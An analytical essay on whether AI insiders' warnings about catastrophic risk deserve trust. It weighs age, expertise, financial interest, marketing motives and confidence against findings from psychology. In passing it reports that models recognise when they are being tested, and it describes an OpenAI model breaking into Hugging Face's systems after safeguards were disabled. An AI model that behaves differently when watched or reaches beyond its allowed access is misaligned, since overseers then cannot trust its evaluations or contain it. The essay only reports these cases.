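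Computer science, the field of many AI researchers, shows a related pattern. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles from 71 leading conferences. Newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of its articles when reviewers could see authors' names than when they could not, after accounting for the conference's size, age and reputation. Conferences choose their own review systems, though, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap.

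### Experiments on a speaker's age

Reviewers judged Inoua's name and standing, not his age. Most research on the age of people who give warnings is about climate change, where young campaigners have been prominent.

Sabherwal, Ballew and colleagues (2021), in *The Greta Thunberg Effect*, surveyed 1,303 American adults in November 2019. People who were more familiar with Thunberg were more willing to take collective action on global warming, partly because they believed more strongly that people like them could make a difference. The link held across age groups and after the researchers accounted for general support for climate activists, though it may have been stronger among liberals. But people who already wanted to act may have paid more attention to her, and in The Conversation's *Greta Thunberg effect* the researchers accept that they cannot be sure she caused the effect. The survey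 does suggest that a speaker can be influential despite being young.

Experiments that vary the speaker's age have found small effects or none. Ayalon and Roy (2023), in *The role of chronological age in climate change attitudes*, showed 250 Australians a statement from a climate activist whose stated age was randomly set to 16, 40, 61 or 72. The activist's age made no significant difference to how responsible people felt for climate change or how motivated they were to fight it. With about 62 people for each age, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a point on its seven-point scales. Ayalon and Roy also didn't ask whether people believed the activist.

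In the first study in Farinha and Rosa's *Just Chill!* (2022), 276 people, nearly all Portuguese, read the same speech, attributed either to Thunberg or to the actress and climate campaigner Jane Fonda. They rated Thunberg lower than Fonda on a seven-point scale for competence (4.53 against 5.15), trustworthiness (4.62 against 5.36) and warmth (3.36 against 4.63).

In a second study, with 228 people, Farinha and Rosa replaced them with a fictional teenager called Carolina and a fictional older woman called Amélia. The ratings for competence and warmth were almost identical, and Carolina scored slightly lower for trustworthiness, at 5.09 against 5.40. Readers may have marked Thunberg down more for her public image than for her age. However, participants barely saw Carolina as younger than Amélia (3.31 against 3.59 on a scale from too young to too old), so the second study is a weak test of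 age.

Two other studies suggest that the effect depends on the audience's expectations. *More than Scientists* showed 581 American adults short videos of climate scientists, and found that being older, male and attractive were among the characteristics that mattered most to viewers' motivation to act. The scientists differed in many ways besides age, so the study could not isolate its effect. *Effectively Disenfranchised?* found that young people are most effective when they talk about what climate change will do to their own generation. Coxon's warning rarely appealed to his generation's interests. He asked people to believe him as a researcher, and they may expect researchers to be older.

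### Testimonial injustice

Coxon's defenders might say he suffered what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which a speaker receives less credibility than they deserve because of the listener's prejudice (Fricker, 2007). Her central example is Tom Robinson, the Black man in *To Kill a Mockingbird* whose truthful evidence a white jury refuses to believe. The prejudice wrongs the speaker as someone who knows things, and the listener misses what they could have learned.

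Fricker distinguishes systematic injustice from incidental injustice. Racial prejudice causes systematic injustice because it follows a person through school, work, politics and the courts. If a journal's reviewers are prejudiced against a research method, the injustice is incidental because it harms the people who use that method only in that setting. The reviewers' treatment of Inoua looks incidental if they were prejudiced only against unknown authors.

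Coxon's case is harder to classify. He was hardly silenced, since his posts reached an enormous audience and he had a prestigious job and the support of senior colleagues, but some of that audience could still have treated him unfairly. He reported that models notice when they are being tested, which his work put him in a position to see. Readers who reject that report just because he is 27 treat him unfairly. It is fair to give little weight to his views on international politics, provided the reader would treat a 57-year-old engineer's views the same way.

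Fricker is mainly concerned with speakers who get too little credibility, but Smith's extra credibility is also a problem. Journals have limited space and legislators have limited time, so when a famous person gets more attention than their argument deserves, someone else usually gets less.

### What age and degrees predict

Whether doubt about a young or uncredentialed speaker is prejudice depends partly on how well age and degrees predict accuracy. For forecasts about politics and economics, they do not seem to predict it, at least among people who already know the subject. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Having a doctorate or more years of experience made almost no difference to their accuracy. University students who had only short briefings did clearly worse than the experts, so some knowledge helped.

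In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers and colleagues (2015) studied what distinguishes good forecasters, using a forecasting tournament run for US intelligence agencies. Over two years, 743 volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events. The better forecasters scored higher on tests of reasoning and political knowledge and were more willing to consider evidence against their own views. They also spent longer on questions and updated their forecasts more often. Training in probability and working in teams also improved accuracy. People who did well one year tended to do well the next, so their results were not just luck.

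None of these traits is a matter of age or rank, and a listener can look for several of them in a forecast. For instance, a forecaster who has published successive estimates and explained each change has shown a habit of the best performers. But the tournament required participants to have a bachelor's degree, so its results are weak evidence about people without one, such as Yudkowsky. Most of its questions also concerned events within about a year, so people who did well in it might still be poor at predicting superintelligence.

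Research on scientists gives some support to both sides of the argument about age. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019) found that younger biomedical researchers were more likely to build on recent ideas. The papers most likely to do so had a young first author and a more experienced last author, who in biomedicine is usually the senior scientist. Many new ideas fail, so researchers who try them early are not necessarily right about them.

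Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, studied how old Nobel laureates were when they did their prize-winning work. By 2000, hardly any had done it before the age of 30, partly because scientists now have more to learn first. The main exception was physics in the early twentieth century, when many physicists made major discoveries very young because quantum mechanics had made much of the older knowledge less useful.

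AI may currently be more like early quantum physics than a settled science. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so nobody has decades of experience with such models. A 27-year-old who has spent three years training them may know more about their behaviour than a professor who made their name with earlier methods. But an older person may well have the advantage on arms races, regulation and industrial accidents, which have a much longer history.

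### Epistemic trespassing

Someone who calls Coxon unqualified to discuss politics might be referring to his field rather than his age. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) uses the title phrase for experts passing judgment on matters outside their field. *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (Ballantyne and Dunning, 2018) gives the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who promoted vitamin C's health benefits although medical experts denied them. A reader who trusted Pauling on vitamin C because of his prize was relying on a real credential from a different field.

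This supports part of Bode's complaint. He pointed out that AI researchers "are not sociologists, anthropologists, or historians", and many of their forecasts do depend on how people and institutions behave. *The AI guys meet national security* criticised Aschenbrenner along these lines in June 2024. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his essay, by presenting AI as a matter of national security, raises the chance of the dangerous contest between nations that it describes. Experience in training models does not equip anyone to judge whether presenting AI this way has that effect.

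But nobody has expertise in every field the question involves. Ballantyne calls questions that require expertise from several fields "hybridized". *On "Epistemic Trespassing" and Intellectual Modesty* gives the example of moving America's electricity grids to renewable energy, which requires knowledge of engineering, climate science and other fields. An engineer who answers alone is trespassing, even though they know more than a layperson. A group of experts from the relevant fields could answer it responsibly.

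Forecasts of an AI catastrophe also combine judgments from different fields. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an 80% chance that companies will be able to build superintelligence by 2035, and a 50% chance that governments will let them if they can. Together, these give a 40% chance that superintelligence is built by then. The engineer may have good grounds for the first number but little more than a guess for the second. If a political scientist persuaded them to lower the second to 20%, the result would fall to 16%, even though the technical estimate had not changed.

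Critics have the same problem. A historian can question Aschenbrenner's account of the Cold War with some authority, but needs help to judge whether models will be able to do AI research by 2027. A computer scientist who makes the reassuring claim that governments would never allow a dangerous system to be built is also speaking outside their field.

Some writers think Ballantyne is too strict. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to assign a subject to a particular group of experts, and objects that Ballantyne overlooks the benefits outsiders can bring. The objection is strong for AI risk because the subject belongs to no established profession and some of the first people to study it seriously, including Yudkowsky, were outsiders. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, accept that people can often have good reason to judge matters outside their field, but add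 that they need to know how and to whom to defer. A young AI researcher writing about war would therefore need to take military historians' disagreements seriously before reaching a conclusion, and readers can check for this without knowing the researcher's age.

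## Insider status and financial interest

A job at an AI company gives a speaker access to evidence that outsiders lack, and it usually comes with a salary and shares. Almost every insider has both the access and the financial interest, so listeners can emphasise whichever suits them. Jacob Coxon's defenders mention his three years of training models, while many critics of the warnings mention money. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public when Coxon resigned and Evan Hubinger backed him. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that the sale could value the company at $2 trillion. A financial interest like that could make a warning wrong in more than one way.

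### Knowledge bias and reporting bias

In 1978, the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two suspicions a listener might have about a speaker. One is knowledge bias, in which the speaker's background has distorted their view of the subject, though they may report that view honestly. The other is reporting bias, in which the speaker knows the truth but has a reason not to say it, such as wanting to please an employer or audience.

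*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the experiment. Participants read about a small town whose main company had to change how it disposed of waste. The company could make major changes and risk financial trouble, or make gradual ones and risk permanently polluting the local river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a pro-environment speech. The researchers varied whether his past linked him to industrial or environmental interests, and whether he spoke to company workers or to a group of environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

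When the lawyer's environmental background predicted what he would say, participants thought he was sincere but had a biased view of the facts. When he told an audience what it wanted to hear, they thought he was insincere. In both cases, he persuaded them less than when he said something unexpected.

Several other experiments found that people who speak against expectation seem more honest and are more persuasive, though Wood notes that the effect did not always appear. One experiment, by Koeske and Crano in 1968, included a speaker listeners had no expectations about. A speaker who said what listeners expected was slightly less credible than this one but equally persuasive. An obvious interest may therefore hurt a speaker less than critics hope, and much of the difference between expected and unexpected speakers may come from the extra credit people give to someone who defies expectation.

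People who argue about AI insiders often fail to distinguish reporting bias from knowledge bias. Critics who say that Anthropic's staff are talking up the company before a share sale are alleging reporting bias, and proof that the staff are honest would answer them. It would not answer critics who say that the staff have lost perspective after years among people who expect superintelligence, because that is an allegation of knowledge bias.

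Anthropic's hiring may reduce bias from financial interest but increase bias from prior belief. In August 2026, Mills reported that all candidates have a culture interview, which includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. Applicants can guess the right answer, so the question may not screen out many people. To the extent that it does, the company hires people who care less about money and already share its view of AI.

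A listener who knows the direction and size of a bias can correct for it. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) define a source's bias as the expected difference between its report and the truth, and its expertise as how closely its reports correspond to what people later verify. A mechanic who is friends with the seller of a car, and always values it $500 too high, is still very useful to a buyer who knows to subtract $500. But nobody knows whether to raise or lower Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years, or by how much.

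### Speaking against one's interest

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed in 1966 that a speaker can be more persuasive when he seems to be arguing against his own interest. They gave students a newspaper interview with a habitual criminal called Joe "the Shoulder" Napolitano, who argued either that the courts should be tougher or that they should be more lenient. Other students read the same views from a respected public official. Napolitano was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for tougher courts, but when he argued for more lenient ones, students' opinions moved slightly the other way.

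It is clear what a criminal wants from the courts, but much less clear what an AI researcher who owns shares in an AI company wants from a warning. The warning could impress investors, or it could lead to laws that cut the company's profits. The direction of the interest matters a lot. In the earlier example of a biased expert, a warning raised the estimated risk from 10% to 16% if the expert's side gained from alarm, but to 50% if it gained from reassurance.

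Coxon weakened his own case when he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so listeners have good reason to believe him. Hubinger said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which would be an odd thing to tell customers or regulators, although someone who thinks fear helps sell AI would disagree. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, called the warnings "doomsday narratives". Nvidia earns more when AI companies build faster, so his dismissal is weak evidence that the danger is small.

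Wood predicted that speaking against interest would not help when the speaker's position was very far from the listener's own, because the listener would refuse to believe that the facts had led the speaker to it. This may apply to warnings of human extinction, which is very far from what most people expect.

### Resignations that cost something

Coxon's resignation may be a costly signal, meaning an act that requires too great a sacrifice from someone who does not mean what they say. He told Mills that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested (become his to keep), and that he therefore had nothing more to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Employees have to stay for six months before any shares vest, so if he had been there for only about six weeks, as Ian Bremmer wrote, he left more than four months before vesting, not two.

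The value of the shares he gave up is not public, so it is unclear how much this cost him. Coxon also still owns equity in OpenAI. He could profit if frightening talk raises the value of AI companies in general, but he could lose money if legislators respond with the temporary ban he suggested. His remaining shares therefore don't give him a clear financial reason to either alarm or reassure people.

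Daniel Kokotajlo took a better documented risk. When he left OpenAI in April 2024, the company was asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and telling them they would lose even their vested equity if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, although his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he and his family owned. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements the following month, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. That promise doesn't weaken the signal, because Kokotajlo expected to lose the money when he refused.

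Geoffrey Hinton gave up much less money when he left Google in 2023, ten years after selling it his company. Mills writes that other researchers who have resigned over safety, particularly from Google, also left after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. But Hinton's departure did remove a source of reporting bias, since he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. He also told the New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work. Few scientists would say that for publicity, because it casts doubt on the work people admire them for.

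Giving up money can still mislead a listener about a speaker's motives. A sincere person and an insincere one lose the same amount, so the signal works only if the insincere person would get less in return. Someone who expected fame, a book contract or a job at a campaign group might give up shares without believing the warning. Someone who disliked the job might have left anyway. Coxon's case looks better than most on this point, since he accused both of his former employers and was reportedly leaving the industry, but tens of millions of people now know his name, so fame remains a possible motive.

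If a listener accepts that Coxon is completely sincere, how much his warning should change their view of the danger depends on how researchers come to believe in it. Suppose 60% of people in his position would believe in the danger if it were real, and 30% would if it were not. A sincere warning then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises an estimate from 10% to 18%. A larger sacrifice cannot raise it further, because a sacrifice can only prove sincerity, which the listener already accepts.

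A speaker's sincerity is stronger evidence when he is reporting an observation. Suppose Coxon would notice models recognising tests 19 times out of 20 if they did so, and would mistakenly think he had noticed it once in 20 times if they did not. His sincere report then has a likelihood ratio of 19, which would raise the estimated probability that models recognise tests from 10% to 68%. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose $1.7 million is similarly good evidence that he meant what he said about OpenAI, but only his forecasting record can show whether he is good at predicting AI.

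### The case that the warnings are advertising

In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats, and so advertises, companies' claims about the power of their technology. He complained mainly about academics, journalists and film-makers, who he said accepted companies' promises of extraordinary change and replaced the good consequences with bad ones, without asking whether the technology worked as well as claimed. Critics can gain from this, since a more powerful technology is a more important subject for their books and research grants.

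In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) accuses AI companies of criti-hype, which he defines as the use of "hyperbolic self-criticism" to promote the power of technology. He argues that companies would pay a great deal for a fraction of the press coverage that these predictions attract, and that journalists repeat the numbers without asking for evidence. He says that when a new catastrophe appears in the news, he cannot tell whether it is real or whether a company is about to sell shares.

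This kind of advertising would carry little risk for a company. An investor who hears that a product might end civilisation may conclude that it is capable enough to do office work well. Customers cannot demand a refund because the catastrophe has not happened yet, and nobody can sue over an event ten years in the future. But fraud, deepfakes and the use of copyrighted work already have victims who can sue. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who has said that talk of extinction may provide a smokescreen for such harms whether or not anyone intends it to.

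Alarm about AI can also shift blame from a company's staff to its model, which is more flattering to the company. After an OpenAI model got into Hugging Face's systems in July, many reports described it as having "gone rogue". But according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball quotes, the engineers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and could have stopped it at any time had they been watching.

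Another version of the argument concerns regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Hussain (2026), in *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?*, reports a New York Post investigation in which industry insiders accused OpenAI and Anthropic of overselling their incidents to win rules that would keep out competitors. Hussain argues that once the leading companies define safety, compliance costs rise fastest for rivals, foreign companies and open-source projects. A start-up with 20 employees may be unable to pay for the outside evaluators and legal department that a $2 trillion company can easily afford.

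The science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, which makes his objection harder to answer. According to the headline summary of his article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". His explanation is that Silicon Valley has promoted a myth of brilliant men building machines that the rest of us cannot understand, and now seems to believe it. In Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's terms, this is knowledge bias. A resignation cannot refute this objection, because someone who believes a myth may give up a fortune for it.

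Ball also questions whether Coxon drew on inside knowledge. When CNN asked how AI could cause human extinction, Coxon began with the OpenAI hacking incident, which was already public. Ball says he could have made up the same story himself, and complains that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at 10%. Both are reasonable complaints about the forecasts. If an insider's argument rests on public facts, listeners should not give it extra weight because of who made it, but they can also assess it without trusting the insider.

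### Testing the marketing explanation

The claim that warnings about AI risk are mainly marketing can be checked against what people have said and done. If it were true, people with nothing to sell would rarely give such warnings, insiders would be calmer in private than in public, and AI companies would gain from the measures that people giving the warnings propose.

People without shares in AI companies gave these warnings before the companies existed. Ball mentions Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, more than a year before OpenAI's founding and about seven years before Anthropic's. This fits poorly with the claim in his article's subtitle that the AI industry imposed the story. More likely, the industry's founders adopted an existing idea and gave it a much larger audience. Yoshua Bengio, who has spent his career mainly in universities, also warns of extinction.

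Surveys of researchers are more mixed. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Hubinger's estimate is well within the range of opinion in his field. But Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts had received money from effective altruist funders, and that some researchers suspected this had influenced how it framed the questions.

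University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Of these, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater (Tech Brew, 2025). RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes what 3,718 of them wrote about their concerns. Malicious use was the most common concern, at only 10.6%, and most researchers were not preoccupied with extinction.

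The two surveys are less contradictory than they look. An open question about concerns shows what comes to mind first, so someone who writes "fraud" may still think extinction has a 10% chance. A person can also expect AI's benefits to exceed its risks while thinking a small chance of disaster deserves attention. Both surveys are now old for a fast-moving field. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer one in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models.

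Experts outside the companies also disagree for reasons unrelated to money. At a briefing described in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026), Ramón López de Mántaras, a Spanish AI researcher, saw the warnings as marketing, a distraction and an attempt to avoid responsibility. Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre in Santiago de Compostela, said there was no basis for claiming that the world was on the brink of an existential risk, though he was worried about cybersecurity. He also said academic research had fallen behind the companies for lack of investment. Academics like Barro have less reason to promote the companies' products, but they may also have seen less of what the newest models can do.

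Lack of familiarity might explain some of the calm among independent experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which those who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, or equally because people who are already worried read the arguments.

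The limited evidence on private statements mostly counts against the marketing explanation. Coxon said that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, whereas a marketing campaign would require them to sound more worried in public. This is one man's account, and outsiders cannot check it. Emails from the founding of OpenAI, which became public through a lawsuit, provide some support. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and had concluded that it almost certainly could not. He then suggested that someone other than Google should develop it first. The email shows both worry and ambition, and Altman sent it months before there was an OpenAI to advertise.

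Time magazine reported that in 2023, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation of AI, OpenAI lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. This is a good reason to distrust what the company says about regulation. It is weaker evidence about whether its staff privately believe in the danger, since people can fear a technology and still dislike a particular law.

Who gains depends on the remedy. Rules that require outside evaluators in every AI company, which Dario Amodei proposed and Altman quickly supported, could suit large companies for the reason Hussain gives. A temporary ban on improving what models can do, which Coxon raised, would hurt the leading companies first. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated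 AI research. Such tools could restrain the leaders or protect their position by slowing everyone trying to catch up.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have had little direct effect on small companies, so large companies that wanted safety rules in order to burden small rivals might have had little reason to support it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic asked for changes and then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Most of the large companies therefore resisted rules that would have applied to them, as Jones would predict, but Anthropic's position is harder to fit into his account.

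The timing of the announcements is weaker evidence of a campaign than it may seem. According to Hussain, the sequence looked carefully planned, with OpenAI's announcement on 21 July and Anthropic's nine days later. But Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion on 16 July. As the victim, it had its own reasons to publish, and once it had, OpenAI could hardly keep quiet. Anthropic may have wanted publicity, or it may have checked its own records after reading about a competitor's accident.

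Even proof that someone profits from a warning would not settle whether the danger is real. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. A legislator could reasonably agree with the Baptists about drink and still write the law so that bootleggers gained less from it.

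On the whole, marketing plausibly explains how companies word and time their announcements. It does not explain well why people like Hubinger hold their beliefs, since he was publishing research on models with unintended goals years before Anthropic had a product to sell. Ball's charge of knowledge bias holds up much better against these tests. Answering it requires evidence about AI, or about how well insiders have predicted AI, and more proof of their good character would not help.

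### Workers who keep quiet

Insiders who speak publicly may not be representative of those who don't. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity or vesting.

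The headline calls these safety concerns, but the question covered "safety, capability, or accuracy". The 82% would therefore include workers who said nothing about a chatbot giving wrong opening hours or a model escaping its test environment. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than insiders at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey about keeping quiet.

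Movchan Agency produced the survey and published it on its own blog. A striking result brings the agency attention, so readers who discount Anthropic's warnings as publicity should discount the survey just as much. The 82% would deserve more weight if it came from a known number of people recruited at random from named companies. Without those conditions, it is best treated as a sign that the problem exists, not as a measure of its size.

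If fear of losing equity keeps people quiet, the usual suspicion about shares needs some revision, because employees with unvested equity would have a reason to withhold some of their concerns about danger. The public would then hear too few warnings from inside the companies. But nearly a quarter of the workers also said that their company overstated what its AI could do. Jones could cite that figure to support his charge of hype, while Coxon's defenders could cite the fear of losing equity.

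### What happens when speakers disclose an interest

One remedy is to make speakers declare their interests so that listeners can adjust for them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in 2005 by having people estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and got advice from someone who had examined it more closely. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed high.

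Advisers with an interest in accuracy suggested about $16 per jar on average. Those with an interest in high guesses suggested about $20 when that interest was undisclosed and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were less accurate than without disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure made advisers feel free to exaggerate because the estimators had fair warning. Advisers may also have raised their figures because they expected estimators to discount them.

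Sunita Sah, with Loewenstein and Cain, later found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict of interest but could feel more pressure to follow the advice. This was partly because refusing would suggest that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure fell when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private.

The jar experiment suggests that declaring an interest is of limited use to listeners who don't know how to adjust for it, although guessing the value of coins is very different from judging the risk of extinction, and the advisers had no public reputation to protect. When Coxon tells an interviewer that he owns OpenAI equity, listeners learn that he has an interest, but not how much it has influenced him or in which direction. Most people already distrust the leaders of AI companies, so they would learn little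 from a formal declaration by Amodei.

### Warning and staying

Most insiders who warn about AI have not resigned. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) include Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. Another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote of a "deadly race" towards machines that improve themselves. These people have better access to current evidence than Coxon now does, but they still work on the technology they describe.

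Research on climate scientists suggests that listeners will hold it against speakers if their conduct conflicts with their advice. In 2016, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published two large online surveys in which people read about a climate researcher with either a large or a small carbon footprint who gave advice on saving energy, such as flying less. A large footprint greatly reduced the researcher's credibility, and people said they were less willing to change their own habits. This happened whether or not they thought climate change was important.

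In a 2019 study, the same researchers found that communicators with large carbon footprints lost much less credibility if they had since reduced them. Resigning from an AI company may have a similar effect, although no experiment has tested this.

Part of this reaction is reasonable, because what people do is evidence of what they believe. If Hubinger thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, it is fair to ask why he helps a company build it. But his job has no bearing on whether alignment is solved, just as a climate researcher's flights have no bearing on how much carbon dioxide warms the planet. Attari and colleagues measured trust in the researcher and willingness to follow advice, both of which can fall without anyone changing their mind about the climate.

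The signatories can also answer the charge of hypocrisy. They write that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they ask for a way to slow down together. Similarly, someone can consistently vote for a tax without paying the government extra before it passes. A safety researcher can also argue that the work will go ahead anyway and that it is better to have careful people doing it.

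That argument may be correct, but everyone in the race can make it, and it closely resembles the one Altman gave Musk in 2015 for starting another AI company. It also gives the person making it a reason to keep a well-paid job. A listener could test it by asking what would make the person leave, and whether they wrote that down before their shares became valuable. Listeners also lose something when an insider leaves, since models change so quickly that a former employee's inside knowledge may be out of date within a year.

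## Enthusiasm, alarm and stated confidence

Two insiders with the same job, shares and beliefs can describe the same danger very differently. One may write that the companies are "gambling with our lives", as Jacob Coxon did, while another uses the language of a risk assessment. Listeners notice how sure, excited or alarmed a speaker sounds, and how harshly the speaker treats opponents.

Confidence and alarm are easy to confuse. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, so he may well think it probably won't happen. But a 10% chance of eight billion deaths averages out to 800 million deaths, so someone who believes that has reason to sound alarmed. A listener who takes Hubinger's alarm as a prediction of extinction has misunderstood him.

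### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, who each gave the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning the stated probabilities roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Confidence also influenced how much students thought an adviser knew and how many correct calls they thought the adviser had made. Price and Stone call this rule of thumb, judging advisers by their confidence, the confidence heuristic.

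Trusting the more confident adviser can mean getting worse forecasts. Suppose two advisers both correctly predict whether a stock will rise or fall 70% of the time, but one always claims to be 70% sure and the other 95% sure. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The first adviser scores 0.21 and the second 0.27. The second adviser's overconfidence makes their score worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing about stocks would get by saying 50% every time.

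Confident speakers can lose their advantage when listeners see them make a mistake, as Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the two experiments. In the first, 48 students read a court transcript with a witness who was either absolutely sure or openly uncertain. They found the sure witness more credible, but favored the uncertain one if the witness had made a mistake about when a thief left a room. In the second, 103 people at first believed a confident witness to a car accident over a hesitant one. After learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the hesitant witness more credible.

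This only works if listeners find out about the mistake. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) had people guess strangers' weights from photographs, with help from a fictional adviser who was on average either 95% or 30% confident. In the first experiment, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of the first five guesses. They rated the inaccurate adviser's credibility at 2.23 if the adviser was confident and 2.84 if the adviser was hesitant.

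In a second experiment, with 377 people, some participants never learned the true weights. They moved their guesses 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure and 60% of the way towards a hesitant adviser's, whether or not the advice was accurate. Other participants could give up one of the lottery tickets they hoped to earn in exchange for feedback. Confidence discouraged them from checking the advice in this way, with 35% of those with a confident adviser ever doing so, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one.

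People get no feedback on a forecast of human extinction. Anyone can later check forecasts about next year's models, but finding them takes time, so they are closer to the version of the experiment in which feedback has a price. If people treat AI forecasters the way they treat advisers who estimate strangers' weights, they will check the most confident forecasters least often.

In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, however, Palmeira and Heath (2025) report that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was very certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The confidence heuristic suggests that this title would win over some readers, but Palmeira and Heath's result suggests that more reflective readers might trust Yudkowsky and Soares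 less because of it.

### Insults and excitement

Speakers seem to lose credibility when they attack their opponents. In an online experiment reported in *Hot topics in science communication* (König and Jucks, 2019), people saw a scientific debate in which one speaker used either neutral or aggressive language. The difference could be as small as calling mistakes "really dumb". People trusted the aggressive speaker less, found his information less credible, and felt they had learned less from the debate.

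The same researchers expected enthusiasm to help. In *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* (König and Jucks, 2019), 270 German students read a forum post about combining AI with brain scans. Half saw a version with added phrases such as "simply groundbreaking". The post's author said he worked for either a university or an industry lobbying group. Students rated him and his post from 1 to 7.

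| Rating | Neutral post | Enthusiastic post |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the information | 5.11 | 4.48 |
| Author's expertise | 5.44 | 4.90 |
| How manipulative the author seemed | 2.70 | 3.85 |

Students apparently took the speaker's excitement as a sign that he was trying to persuade them. Enthusiasm also lowered the scientist's rating for integrity, from 4.79 to 4.28, but left the lobbyist's unchanged at about 4.55. König and Jucks suggest that people expect scientists to be objective and lobbyists to advocate for a position.

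*Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility* reports a similar penalty for positive language. But in the 2019 experiment, a woman had asked a neutral question, so an excited answer may have seemed out of place. The experiment also tested delight, and nobody knows whether fear has the same effect. It might not, because a speaker who sounds calm about a deadly danger could seem insincere.

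Harsh language can also persuade people. Vargiu and colleagues (2024) asked people for their opinion on a controversial political issue before and after they read a civil or uncivil message, and found that incivility did not necessarily make the message less persuasive. People with more populist attitudes responded better to uncivil messages. *Call them COVIDiots* found that an aggressive style could work for speakers the audience felt close to. In a review of science communication, Sauerland (2024) still recommends neutral language, which seems sensible for speakers who cannot choose their audience.

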